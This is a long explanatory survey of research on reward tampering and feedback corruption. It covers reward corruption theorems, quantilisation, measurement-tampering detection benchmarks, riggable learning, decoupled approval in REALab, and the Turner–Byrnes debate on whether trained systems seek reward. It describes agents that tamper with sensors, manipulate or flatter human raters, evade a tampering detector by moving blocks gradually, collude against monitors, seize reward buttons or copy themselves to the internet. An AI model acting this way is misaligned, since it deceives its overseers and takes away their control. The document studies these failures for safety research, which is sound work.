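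Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 per step in the shower and 0.9 for baking cakes. These observations fit both of the following worlds.

| Activity | Observed reward | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking cakes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In world B, each true reward is 1 minus the corresponding reward in world A. The robot gets the same observations in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it bakes for 100 steps, it earns 90 in world A and 10 in world B. If it showers for 100 steps, it earns 0 in world A and 100 in world B. Whatever it does over 100 steps, the two totals add up to 100.

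The best possible totals are 90 in world A and 100 in world B, so a robot that only bakes has a regret of 90 in world B, and one that only showers has a regret of 90 in world A. A robot that splits its time equally has a regret of 45 in both worlds, and no other plan has a lower worst-case regret.

Everitt and colleagues pair every possible world with its mirror image in this way. Let M be the class of all such worlds, with every true reward function and every form of corruption allowed, and let Reg(M, π) be the largest regret that a way of acting π can suffer in any of them. Then for every π,

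Reg(M, π) ≥ ½ × max over π′ of Reg(M, π′).

This result is called a *no-free-lunch theorem*. If nothing is known about how rewards go wrong, no agent can have a worst-case loss less than half that of the worst possible agent.

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can have nearly the highest possible regret even if it treats its reward as evidence about the true reward, as Everitt and Hutter had earlier proposed. This can happen even when few states are corrupt and many are good. After exploring, the agent settles on the state whose observed reward seems to be the best evidence of high true reward, but that state is corrupt in some world that fits everything the agent has seen.

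In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the reward for showering only while it is in the shower, where its sensor fails, so it needs evidence from elsewhere. In what Everitt and colleagues call *decoupled* reinforcement learning, an agent in one state can learn the value of another. The robot might ask someone in the kitchen about the shower, learn from stories what people value, or return to the laboratory for a careful evaluation.

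If the designers have ensured that nothing corrupts the evaluation in the laboratory, one such report is enough. Otherwise, the robot can take a majority vote. Suppose the robot receives reports about the shower's reward in three rooms, at most one of which garbles reports. The report it receives in the shower is 1, while those in the kitchen and hall are 0. At least two reports must be correct, and correct reports agree, so the true reward is 0. With at most q corrupt states, reports received in more than 2q states are always enough. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the average regret per step of an agent that uses such evidence falls to zero over time.

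Watching what a person does is less reliable, because the robot sees the person act only in its current situation. If it misreads people's actions in a particular room, it may have no other way to learn how much they like that room.

The majority vote works when faults are few and tied to particular places. If the person in the kitchen and the people who wrote the stories make the same mistake, the vote will repeat it. Everitt and colleagues say that errors of human judgement probably need a different analysis. Deliberate tampering can also break the assumption that faults are tied to places. A photograph taped to the robot's own lens moves with the robot from room to room, so it may corrupt everything the robot learns through that camera.

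### Settling for a good option

Even without extra sources of information, designers can limit the loss by making the agent optimise less aggressively. A *quantilising* agent chooses at random among all the states whose observed reward reaches some threshold, rather than going to the one with the highest observed reward, and then stays there.

Everitt and colleagues prove that, with a suitable threshold, the agent's average regret per step is at most

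1 − (1 − √(q/N))²,

where N is the number of states and q the largest number that may be corrupt. The result assumes that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common, with at least 10 percent of them worth more than 0.9, at least 20 percent worth more than 0.8, and so on.

With 1,000 states and at most one corrupt state, the threshold is about 0.97. At least 32 states have a true reward that high, so the agent has a roughly 3 percent chance of choosing the corrupt one. Otherwise, its true reward is no more than about 3 percent below the maximum. Together, these two possibilities reduce its reward by about 0.06 a step. An agent that always takes the highest observed reward can lose almost all of the available reward, because it will choose a corrupt state whenever that state appears to be the best.

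A small experiment used a grid with several tiles truly worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. Q-learning got an average observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. A quantilising agent got about the same observed reward, but its true reward was between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on its threshold. Its results varied widely between runs because it sometimes chose the corrupt tile and stayed there.

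Quantilisation, which picks at random from an agent's high-scoring options, helps only when good options greatly outnumber those that score well because of false inputs. As the agent gets better at finding ways to tamper, more of its high-scoring options may rely on false inputs, and quantilisation offers less protection.

### Two mechanisms behind the same reading

Hibbard's agent and the belief-based agent both need someone to find the intended quantity inside a learned model. It might be easier to notice when a good reading arose in an unusual way. The Alignment Research Center's essay *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explores this possibility.

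The essay describes a model that predicts what sensors will show after each possible action. It may predict smiling faces because people will be happy, or because someone will have tampered with the cameras. ARC calls these two *mechanisms*. Real readings fit together because they come from a coherent world, whereas someone has to design fake readings to do so. If the model uses different internal processes for the two predictions, a detector that examines those processes could flag the suspicious prediction without anyone having to define happiness.

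No one knows whether such a detector can always be found. To show how the search might fail, ARC uses the Fermat test, a method for recognising prime numbers. To test a number n, one picks a smaller number a and checks whether a^n leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes, and almost every other number fails for some choice of a. But 561 passes for every a, although it equals 3 × 11 × 17.

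Primes and numbers like 561 pass the Fermat test for different reasons. A number n with no repeated prime factors passes for every a if p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. A prime meets this condition trivially because its only prime factor is itself. The number 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, meets it because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16. Someone searching for a prime with some rare extra property, using only the Fermat test, might find a number like 561 instead. Similarly, a program that searches for actions with good predicted readings might find one that involves tampering, and its predictions alone would not reveal the difference.

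Mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they found efficient tests that tell primes from the composite numbers that pass it. ARC has no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient test can tell apart, but it also has no automatic way to get from the Fermat test to a better one. The essay's author guesses there is perhaps a 20 percent chance that some precise version of the idea is true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering.

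If no efficient test for tampering exists, researchers who examine the model's internal workings have no practical way to detect it. Training the model to answer questions honestly would not help either, because the model could not learn to recognise tampering.

ARC's fallback options include installing so many well-protected sensors that faking all their readings would be harder than doing the task. People could also use other AI systems to look for weaknesses in the sensors. But if a reading is just whatever ends up stored in a data centre, a system that seized the data centre could erase the evidence. ARC also considers it dangerous to rely on physical defences alone against highly capable systems that have a motive to tamper.

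### Testing whether a detector can work

For *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research built four collections of text examples to study this problem experimentally. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that the detector doesn't see during training. In the *trusted* examples, which are simple enough for people to check, the measurements always match the truth. In the *untrusted* ones, every measurement may be yes when the true answer is no, which the researchers call a *fake positive*.

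One collection consists of short Python programs about a vault that initially contains a diamond. Some lines of code are meant to steal the diamond and others to protect it. Three measurements then check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. In one fake positive, a rock of equal hardness has replaced the diamond, and other lines of code have altered the vault so that it reports a diamond's shine and description.

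The detectors start from a language model trained to predict the measurements. Each detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Roger and colleagues compared the detectors with simple baselines, such as a model trained only on the trusted examples.

| Collection | What the measurements check | What a fake positive looks like | Result |
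|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed description | The diamond is gone but all three checks pass | Four techniques beat the baselines |
| Generated stories | A company's profits, checked in three ways | An AI in the story deceives the auditor | The best technique beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Three features of a rewritten text | Other instructions produced similar features | The best technique beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
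| Function correctness | Whether a program passes its tests | A faulty program passes every test | No technique clearly improved on the baselines |

The ceiling is the score of a detector trained with the true answers. The paper's text and summary table differ on how close the four techniques came to the ceiling for the diamonds.

One of the more successful techniques looks for evidence of failed tampering. If a measurement of shine suggests a diamond but a measurement of hardness doesn't, something has probably gone wrong. Researchers train a small classifier to distinguish such inconsistent cases from trusted ones using the language model's internal activity, then use it to look for similar signs in cases where all the measurements agree. This technique requires some tampering attempts to fail and leave traces, so a system that tampered only when it could falsify every measurement would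 provide no examples for training the classifier.

The techniques did worst on function correctness, which Roger and colleagues consider the closest of the four collections to a problem that developers are likely to face. They consider the diamond collection the least realistic. The language models were also much worse at predicting the tests in function correctness than the diamond measurements, so the techniques might work better with a more capable model. The researchers built the mismatches themselves, so none of the collections came from an AI system that had learned to tamper.

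Developers might use such a detector during training to withhold reward whenever it detects tampering. The detector would then be part of the scorer, and an agent could earn more reward by tampering in ways the detector misses.

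## Influencing the people who give the score

When developers train a reward function on people's judgements, such as ratings of a language model's answers, those people are part of the scorer. An agent can then raise its score by *feedback tampering*, which means changing what those people think, what they see or whether they can respond.

Everitt and colleagues give several examples, most of them hypothetical. In one, a city lets an AI system run its water, electricity, traffic and public funding, and residents submit their preferences through a website. The system discovers that it can submit preferences too. It approves everything it does, including submitting these approvals, until the residents' preferences hardly count. In another, a robot can collect rocks more easily than diamonds, so it phrases a question to its user in a way that makes the answer almost certain to be "rocks".

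An agent can also influence a person more subtly through its work, because the person has to see the work before judging it. In an essay from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues give the example of a summary that sounds credible and earns a good rating even though it leaves out key points. Longer interactions strengthen the effect, but the agent has a motive to influence that person even when it gives one answer and receives one rating.

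Scoring predicted futures with the current reward function solves the easy problem of wireheading. The *hard problem* is to make an agent serve a person's wishes without giving it a reason to make that person easy to please. The agent has to learn those wishes from a person it can influence. Penalising the agent in training for meddling with its reward circuitry doesn't solve this, because the agent can still manipulate the person.

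### The expert and the fool

In another version of the grid with rocks and diamonds, each kind of object is worth either +1 or −1 to the user, and the agent doesn't know which. It can visit an expert, who reports the true values, or a fool, who is happy with anything and reports +1 for both. A simple reward model treats any report it receives as correct.

Suppose there are 2 diamonds and 6 rocks, and all combinations of values are equally likely. An agent that asks the expert brings in only what the user wants, which earns 2 × ½ + 6 × ½ = 4 points a step on average. An agent that asks the fool brings in everything and always earns 8 points a step, although the user's average gain is 0.

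Designers could apply the repair for function tampering to the agent's estimate of the reward function. But an agent that foresees changes to its estimate then has a reason to avoid feedback. If the expert and the fool both chase such an agent, it runs from both until one catches it and sets its estimate. After that, it runs only from the other.

An agent that ignores future changes to its estimate has no reason to seek out or avoid the people who give it feedback. It learns from whomever it happens to meet, so designers have to make correct feedback much more likely than false feedback. They also have to train the reward model to reject plans that would cut the user off, since the agent might otherwise do this by accident.

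### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it, and defines what it means for such an agent to steer its own learning. Let h be the agent's history of actions and observations, R a candidate reward function, and μ a possible world. A learning process is a rule that gives the probability P(R | h) of each reward function after each history.

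The process is *uninfluenceable* if it has the form

P(R | h) = sum over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

The right reward function then depends only on which world the agent is in, and the agent's experience only helps it work out which world that is. The process is *riggable* if the agent's actions can change the average reward function it expects to end up with. If this average is the same however the agent acts, from any point onwards, the process is *unriggable*.

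In one example, a child choosing a career asks one parent, who answers "banker" or "doctor", and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking is the easier goal and gives a reward of 10, while medicine gives 1. The same learning rule can have different properties depending on what the child believes about its parents.

| The child's belief | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
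|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. If they may disagree, then in some possible world, asking the mother makes the child a banker and asking the father makes it a doctor. Nothing about that world settles which goal is right, so the child's choice influences the result. But the child can't tell in advance which parent will name the easier career, so it can't push the average result either way. In the last row, the child can tell, so it chooses its goal by choosing whom to ask.

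An agent with a riggable process may accept a loss that serves none of its possible goals. If asking the mother takes 1 point off the child's score whatever its career, the child in the last row still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get as a doctor. Yet asking the father would have been 1 point better by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss.

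Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still reward an agent for tampering with its goals. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it earns its reward if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent can expect more reward if it swaps, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

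Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a large enough set of possible worlds, that gives the same average reward function after every history, so the same behaviour is best under both. In the chess example, some uninfluenceable process therefore also produces an agent that throws the game. An uninfluenceable process makes the goal depend on facts outside the agent's control, but designers still have to choose the right facts.

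The researchers trained agents on a small grid version of the career example. Money lay one square north of the starting point, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. An agent lost 0.1 points for each move. Until an agent asked a parent, its reward was the average of the two reward functions. For comparison, a second agent pursued the goal the mother would have named if the agent had walked straight to her. The researchers counted this goal as the correct one.

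| Parents' answers | Ordinary learner | Score by its own goal | Score by the correct goal | Comparison agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner already knows what the mother will say but has to hear it before the money counts in full. In the second, it avoids asking a question whose answer it knows, because hearing the answer would make the money worthless to it. In the third, it asks the father because he is nearer. When the parents always agreed, both agents asked the father and scored 5.2.

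### Treating feedback as evidence

One way to make learning uninfluenceable is to treat feedback as evidence about a goal that is fixed but unknown. If Θ\* stands for the user's true reward parameters, D for the feedback and S for the state in which the agent receives it, Bayes' rule gives

P(Θ\* | D, S) ∝ P(D | Θ\*, S) × P(Θ\*).

The fool says the same thing whatever the user wants, so P(D | Θ\*, S) is the same for every Θ\* and the fool's answer leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged. More generally, an agent that reasons this way can't expect an action to move its beliefs in a direction it chooses, because the average of its possible later beliefs equals its present belief. According to Everitt and colleagues, its only reason to affect the feedback is to make it more informative. It would want to repair a broken channel to the user, and might put off hard-to-reverse changes until it knew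 more about the user's goal.

All this depends on P(D | Θ\*, S), the probability of each piece of feedback for each possible goal. The agent can't learn it from experience because it never observes Θ\*, so the designers have to specify how a person would respond when informed and calm, or when tired, flattered or deceived by the agent. If they tell the agent that the fool is as reliable as the expert, it may ask both and average their answers.

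Designers will probably need to correct such mistakes later. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in this part of its design, so it has no reason to resist them. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to either settle a great deal in advance or keep a means of correction that the agent may be able to exploit.

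### Feedback from a person the agent has not influenced

Designers can also score the agent by the feedback a person would have given if the agent had not interfered. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. If the agent's goal is whatever someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can't influence the goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain an hour from now, the agent can write the message itself. If the goal is what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still write a message, but it learns nothing about its goal by doing so.

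In Everitt and colleagues' version, designers choose a *safe policy*, one they trust not to corrupt feedback. The agent uses its real experience to predict what feedback it would have received under this policy, and a simple reward model turns the prediction into a reward function. In the grid, the safe policy might keep the agent in the left half, where it can meet only the expert. Even if the agent has actually met both the expert and the fool, only the expert's answer counts, so the reward model can treat that answer as correct.

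This requires a safe policy and an agent that can reason accurately about events that never happened. The imagined feedback is also about a world where the agent behaved cautiously, so it may provide little information about unusual plans that only the real agent would devise.

For systems that answer questions, Armstrong has proposed choosing at random whether anyone reads each answer, and training the system only on the answers that nobody read. The system then can't raise its score by influencing readers. This method suits questions whose answers will become known anyway, such as tomorrow's price of wheat.

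Ward and colleagues discuss two related methods for systems, such as content recommenders, that might change their users' preferences. An *impact measure* penalises the system for any difference between the user's preferences and what they would have been under some baseline. This gives the system a reason to keep the user from developing new interests. A *path-specific objective* leaves out any reward that the system gains through its influence on the user's preferences, so the system has no reason either to change them or to keep them fixed. The system may still change them by accident, and the method doesn't prevent echo chambers.

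### Restricting the agent to unbiased evidence

In Everitt and Hutter's *value reinforcement learning*, the reward signal is only evidence about the agent's utility function, so an unrestricted agent would choose actions that produce convenient evidence.

In their example, a chess agent thinks it two-thirds likely that losing is worth −1 and one-third likely that losing is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 in either case. The unrestricted agent loses on purpose and fixes its reward signal at +1. It then takes the signal as proof that losing was good, so it values this plan at 1.

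The restriction uses two sets of beliefs. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will receive signal r in state s, with any tampering taken into account. C(r | s) is the probability that an honest signal would be r, given what the agent believes about the utility function. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every signal r, in every state s that the action might lead to. When the agent loses and fixes the signal, B gives +1 a probability of 1 while C gives it one third, so the rule forbids the plan. Losing with an honest signal is worth ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

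Everitt and Hutter prove that permitted actions do not change the agent's average belief about the utility function, so it has nothing to gain by falsifying the signal. It still learns from the signal it receives. In a simulation with 20 states, an ordinary agent always went to a state that fixed its reward at the maximum. Under most settings, the restricted agent could go only to states where the signal was not falsified.

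The rule doesn't exclude all false signals. It would allow a fault that swapped praise and blame if the agent expected both equally often, and the agent would then learn the opposite of the truth. The proof shows that the agent has no reason to cause such a fault when it takes a single action and receives a single reward. Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences to future work.

They also assume that B and C agree whenever the signal is honest. Designers could arrange this by calibrating C on a few states they know are free of tampering. In the simulation, which had ten candidate utility functions, two such states were enough. It's an open question how well the method works when the two sets of beliefs agree only roughly.

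### Asking about an action the agent did not take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) change which action is rated. As in MONA, the agent maximises only a supervisor's immediate approval. In ordinary approval training, the supervisor rates the action the agent has just taken, so if that action corrupts the rating, training reinforces the action.

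In *decoupled approval*, the agent's policy produces two actions independently. The agent carries out one, and the supervisor rates the other. Training uses the rating only to make the rated action more or less likely. A tampering action can still corrupt the rating, but that rating is usually for a different action.

Suppose working deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the rating the agent receives at that step. The agent currently chooses each action half the time.

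| Rated action | Average rating, ordinary approval | Average rating, decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 |
| Tamper | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + ½ × 10 = 5 |

With decoupling, corruption inflates both ratings equally, so work keeps its 1-point lead. Uesato and colleagues prove this for two standard learning methods, provided the corruption adds the same amount whichever action the supervisor is rating.

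They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) designed for studying tampering. Most simulations deliver rewards through a channel that the agent can't touch. In REALab, the distance between two blocks on the floor represents the feedback, and the agent can push or carry the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts all later ones.

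The task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then stand on a sensor that opened the way to a large apple worth 10. Kumar and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent read ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. They acknowledge that they have no principled way to tell deliberate tampering from accidental damage, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline. Their baseline was an agent that received its true reward directly and had nothing to gain from the blocks.

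| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline with secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval (policy gradients) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradients) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |

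Most of the improvement came from replacing future reward with immediate approval. The ordinary agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples, while the approval agents tampered only when collecting apples brought them close to a block. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering, and with policy gradients it reduced it to the baseline rate.

The detector caught every episode that involved tampering by an agent that hadn't been trained against it. But the agent that lost reward for detected tampering learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. Decoupled approval doesn't need the supervisor to recognise tampering.

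The supervisor in these experiments was a program trained with access to the true rewards, so its ratings were probably better than a person's would be. People may also find it harder to rate an action the agent didn't take, because they have to imagine the result.

A greater difficulty is that people's judgements rarely shift by the same amount for every question. Kumar and colleagues describe a personal assistant that encourages its user to play addictive games, because this makes the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy. A user who has come to like the games will rate suggestions to play them more highly, but not suggestions to do tax returns. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandizing* if it raises the ratings of that same action, and acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover such cases.

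They suspect that decoupling may still help while such actions are rare. In the example above, suppose tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering. If the agent tampers with probability ε, the average rating of tampering is 10ε, which is below the 1 point for work when ε is under 10 percent. Training then makes tampering rarer, but above 10 percent it makes tampering more common. The method might therefore stop an agent from learning to manipulate its supervisor, but fail if the agent already does this often.

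These 2020 results come from agents that collected apples in a simulated room. MONA used approval of single steps again in 2025. Other researchers have focused on helping people judge better. In *scalable oversight*, a second AI system advises the person who gives the feedback, for example by pointing out an error in a convincing summary. Ward and colleagues argue that this makes deception harder but doesn't remove the motive, because the agent's work still affects the person who determines its reward. The agent also gains a reason to deceive the adviser, and the two systems might cooperate to manipulate the person.

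The person could instead examine the agent's internal workings and withhold reward if the agent was planning to deceive. Ward and colleagues find the same difficulty with this approach, since the agent would then have a reason to disguise them.

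## Does training on a score produce a system that wants the score?

Most of the motives for tampering described so far apply to an agent that chooses its actions to get more reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that training on a reward does not generally produce such an agent. Training uses the reward a system earns to change that system, which may end up pursuing something unrelated to reward.

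In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and moving the gripper towards it. If the robot later learns that the button causes these changes, it could press the button itself, but that would only make it more likely to press the button again. Its training hasn't taught it to seek such changes, so Turner sees no reason for it to start.

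The simplest *policy gradient* methods, which adjust a network's behaviour directly, show what he means:

change in the network = learning rate × G × (direction that makes the chosen action more likely),

where G is the total reward that followed the action. G sets the size of the change, but the network may never receive G as an input. The formula also applies only to actions the network has taken. If a robot has a one-in-a-million chance of tampering in each episode and trains for 10,000 episodes, there is about a 1 percent chance that it tampers even once. Otherwise, training has no act of tampering to reinforce.

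Turner argues that training that selects for high reward need not produce a system that seeks reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people don't make that their main goal. Selection for reward also selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If a game rewards an agent for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for agents that head for red objects.

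Some theorems show that reinforcement learning finds the behaviour with the most reward, but they assume the agent tries everything. A person who learned that way would eventually have to try every addictive drug. Turner expects capable agents to avoid such experiments.

He calls a system a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. He accepts that trained systems may care about reward to some degree, as many people care about pleasure, but doubts that reward will be their main motive.

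### What remains of the box argument

The agent with the magic box, like AIXI, is designed to seek the highest number. Turner agrees that AIXI would take control of its reward, but denies that real training produces anything like AIXI, even in the limit.

Part of the box argument still holds despite this objection. A trained network may well work out that its reward depends on what the camera sees and not on the box. But this knowledge alone gives it no reason to hold a sheet of paper up to the camera. A system that cares about the state of the world gains nothing from a higher reading, even if it is sure that the camera determines its reward.

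The system may even have a reason to leave the camera alone. If it expects training to reinforce using the sheet, it can foresee that it will later do less of what it now values. A current-function agent that foresees changes to its reward function protects that function for the same reason.

In the last step of the argument, the agent guards its reward against people. An agent that doesn't want a high score lacks the original motive for doing this, but it may have another. One of Turner's collaborators remarked that a system with settled values would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from using it to change those values. People could then still end up fighting the system for control of the scorer.

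Accidental tampering is still dangerous because training can reinforce it. If a robot happens to cover its lens during training and receives a high reward, the update makes it more likely to cover the lens again, even if it has learned nothing about cameras. Turner advises keeping the reward button out of a system's reach until the system can predict what pressing it would do.

### Planning, reinterpretation and exploration

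Turner added a note in 2023 saying that his essay addressed model-free policy gradient methods. Model-based agents that choose the plan with the highest predicted reward are designed to pursue reward. Readers of his essay cited AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines a trained network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero searches only board moves, so it can't find a way to tamper, but a similar search over actions in the physical world could. Turner thinks the outcome depends on how much of a system's computation goes into searching while it acts.

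A system might also come to want a high score after most of its training is over. Suppose it has learned a vague aim, such as doing whatever counts as success. Once it understands how its developers trained it, it may conclude that success always meant a high number from the grading program. As with the magic box, its past rewards fit both this reading and the intended one. A system that values clean floors would have nothing to reinterpret, so this reply works only if training has left the aim vague.

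Training on many different tasks makes it more plausible that a system will aim for a high score in general. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that training may favour a single goal that applies everywhere, because more situations reinforce it. Tidying a room and writing a sonnet require different skills, but seeking a high score helps with both. Turner acknowledged this possibility in 2022 but noted that such training selects equally for systems that just do each task.

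The third reply is that an agent can learn to tamper without wanting reward. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of tampering in each episode will tamper about ten times in 10,000 episodes, and training can reinforce each instance. In the REALab simulation, ordinary agents learned to go directly to the blocks that carried their feedback. Their designers lost control of the reward even though the agents may have had no concept of feedback.

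A reader commenting on Turner's essay proposed an experiment to find out when this happens. An agent in a grid does a simple task near its starting point. Later, in another part of the grid, an automatic system sets a row of buttons whose pattern determines the reward. The pattern matches how well the agent did its task in 99 percent of episodes and is random in the rest. An agent that learned to set the buttons itself could collect the reward it would otherwise miss in the random episodes.

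The reader predicted that a policy gradient agent would almost never learn to use the buttons if pressing them at random usually led to a very bad reward, but that a sizeable fraction would learn if random presses did little harm. The reader also predicted that agents planning with a learned model would often learn to use the buttons even when mistakes led to very bad rewards, and expected the most success from agents such as Agent57, which DeepMind designed to explore games where rewards are rare.

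Turner said he would make roughly similar predictions. He argued that an agent that doesn't come across the buttons early will no longer want them by the time it understands them. The reader disagreed about strong explorers, arguing that the features that help an agent find rare rewards also make it act as if reward were its motive. These were forecasts rather than results, but they narrow the dispute to how an agent explores and what it has learned before it can reach the scorer.

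Language models complicate Turner's case further because they learn about rewards, graders and cheating AI systems from text before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement could then strengthen thoughts about reward that are already present. In 2022 Turner argued that a system would develop other values before it had a concept of reward. He withdrew that argument in 2025 and said he considered reward optimisers more likely than before, but he still predicted that standard training alone would not produce one.

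*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* observes that the same argument supports each of the rival predictions about what training produces. A system that seeks reward, a system with a collection of task-related habits and a system with an unrelated long-term goal can all behave in ways that training favours. Developers therefore can't tell from good performance in training which of these systems they have.

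### An agent that wants its button pressed

Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI that learned like a human brain might behave, argued in 2025 that designers could make such an AI want a reward button pressed. The agent he describes plans with a model of the world and keeps learning as it acts. Its designers connect its reward function to a button on a wall, and the agent can see when someone presses the button.

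A press is easy to notice, and reward always follows at once, so the agent would quickly learn to value presses. Byrnes compares this to getting a person hooked on a drug. He doesn't think it would take millions of repetitions, because someone who has eaten one delicious meal at a restaurant can make elaborate plans to return.

Byrnes and Turner reach different conclusions partly because they imagine different training. Turner's robot is attending to rubbish when it earns a reward, while Byrnes's agent is attending to the button. Byrnes also distinguishes wanting the button pressed from wanting reward itself, just as a hungry person wants food and not the brain signal that follows eating. Either desire would still give the agent a reason to take control of the button.

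People could get useful work from this agent by promising to press the button in return. They might ask it to earn a billion dollars, then wait a year while lawyers and accountants checked how it had done so. This would work only while the agent couldn't seize the button or manipulate the people in charge of it. Once it could, it might force people to press the button, build a robot to press it, or get rid of anyone who could interfere. Byrnes calls the plan terrible and says people should abandon it.

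He also considers using the plan briefly, to have the agent invent a better way of controlling AI. But the agent would be rewarded for a proposal that convinced people, whether or not it worked. A second copy of the agent could earn its own reward by criticising the proposal, but both copies would gain from getting control of the buttons and might cooperate to do so.

A commenter doubted that the agent would keep wanting the button, since addicts often wish to be rid of their craving or look for a better drug. Byrnes replied that people want to quit because they have other drives, which the designers would remove from the agent. He added that if the agent tried other red buttons, it would get no reward and would learn that only the real one mattered. The second answer holds only while the agent keeps learning, so it doesn't cover a system that its developers have stopped training.

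Designers could hide the button and deliver the reward unannounced, for example just after the agent sends a good email. Byrnes thinks the agent would then find sending good emails satisfying in itself, which is close to what Turner hopes for. But people can reward only what they notice, so Byrnes expects the agent to learn to value seeming to do well and not getting caught. He expects it would eventually try to copy itself to the internet and gain power there.

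### Satisfying an evaluator or valuing the thing evaluated

Turner illustrates a similar difference by imagining a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. In one version, he comes to care about those things. In the other, he cares only about doing what she would judge to be hard work and good behaviour.

At first the two boys act alike. But suppose the mother is attracted to the gym teacher and, without realising it, thinks better of any plan that involves him. The boy who wants her approval starts spending time near the gym teacher. As this boy gets cleverer, he finds larger flaws in her judgement, and eventually an argument that would make her approve of anything. The boy who wants to work hard has no use for these flaws, because exploiting them wouldn't make him work harder.

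The problem can arise without tampering. A current-function agent leaves its rule alone, but if it aims to find the plan with the highest rating, it has a strong reason to look for plans that the rule overrates.

The more plans an agent considers, the more the evaluator overrates the one that scores best. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best-rated of ten plans will be overrated by about 1.5 points, and the best-rated of a thousand by about 3.2 points. An agent that deliberately searches for the evaluator's errors can find plans that are overrated by far more.

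Turner concludes that designers should stop looking for an evaluator that is safe to maximise and instead use reward to instil the right values. This keeps the agent from searching for the evaluator's errors only if the training works. A mother who praises good behaviour may raise a son who values behaving well or one who values her praise, and she can't tell which from his behaviour while he is young.

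### Whether a score-seeker would be safer

Some researchers think a system that wants its score may be less dangerous than a *schemer*, a system that earns high scores in training only to protect a hidden long-term aim. A system that cares about its score in the current episode has less reason to wait years for a chance to take power.

A system that wants the score may also reveal this when tested. Redwood Research describes an *honest test*, in which developers truthfully offer a system full control of its own training inside an isolated container. A system that cares only about its current reward should accept and set the reward to its maximum. A schemer has a reason to decline, because accepting could stop the developers from deploying it.

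Developers could also use one copy of the system to monitor another. A copy that wants only its own reward gains nothing by covering up the other's misbehaviour, and loses reward if its developers find out. This works less well when the misbehaviour is too subtle for people to verify, because the monitor would no longer expect a reward for reporting it. The monitored copy might also win the monitor's cooperation by promising to reward it after taking over.

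A test that makes the system an honest offer works only if the system believes the offer. A system that suspects a trick may behave well, and if developers train against the behaviour that the test reveals, the system may learn not to believe such offers. The training may also favour a schemer, or a system that gives up reward because it wants to remain in use. Redwood Research expects competition to make this worse. A developer that keeps finding signs of misalignment must deploy the system anyway, train against the signs or fall behind its rivals.

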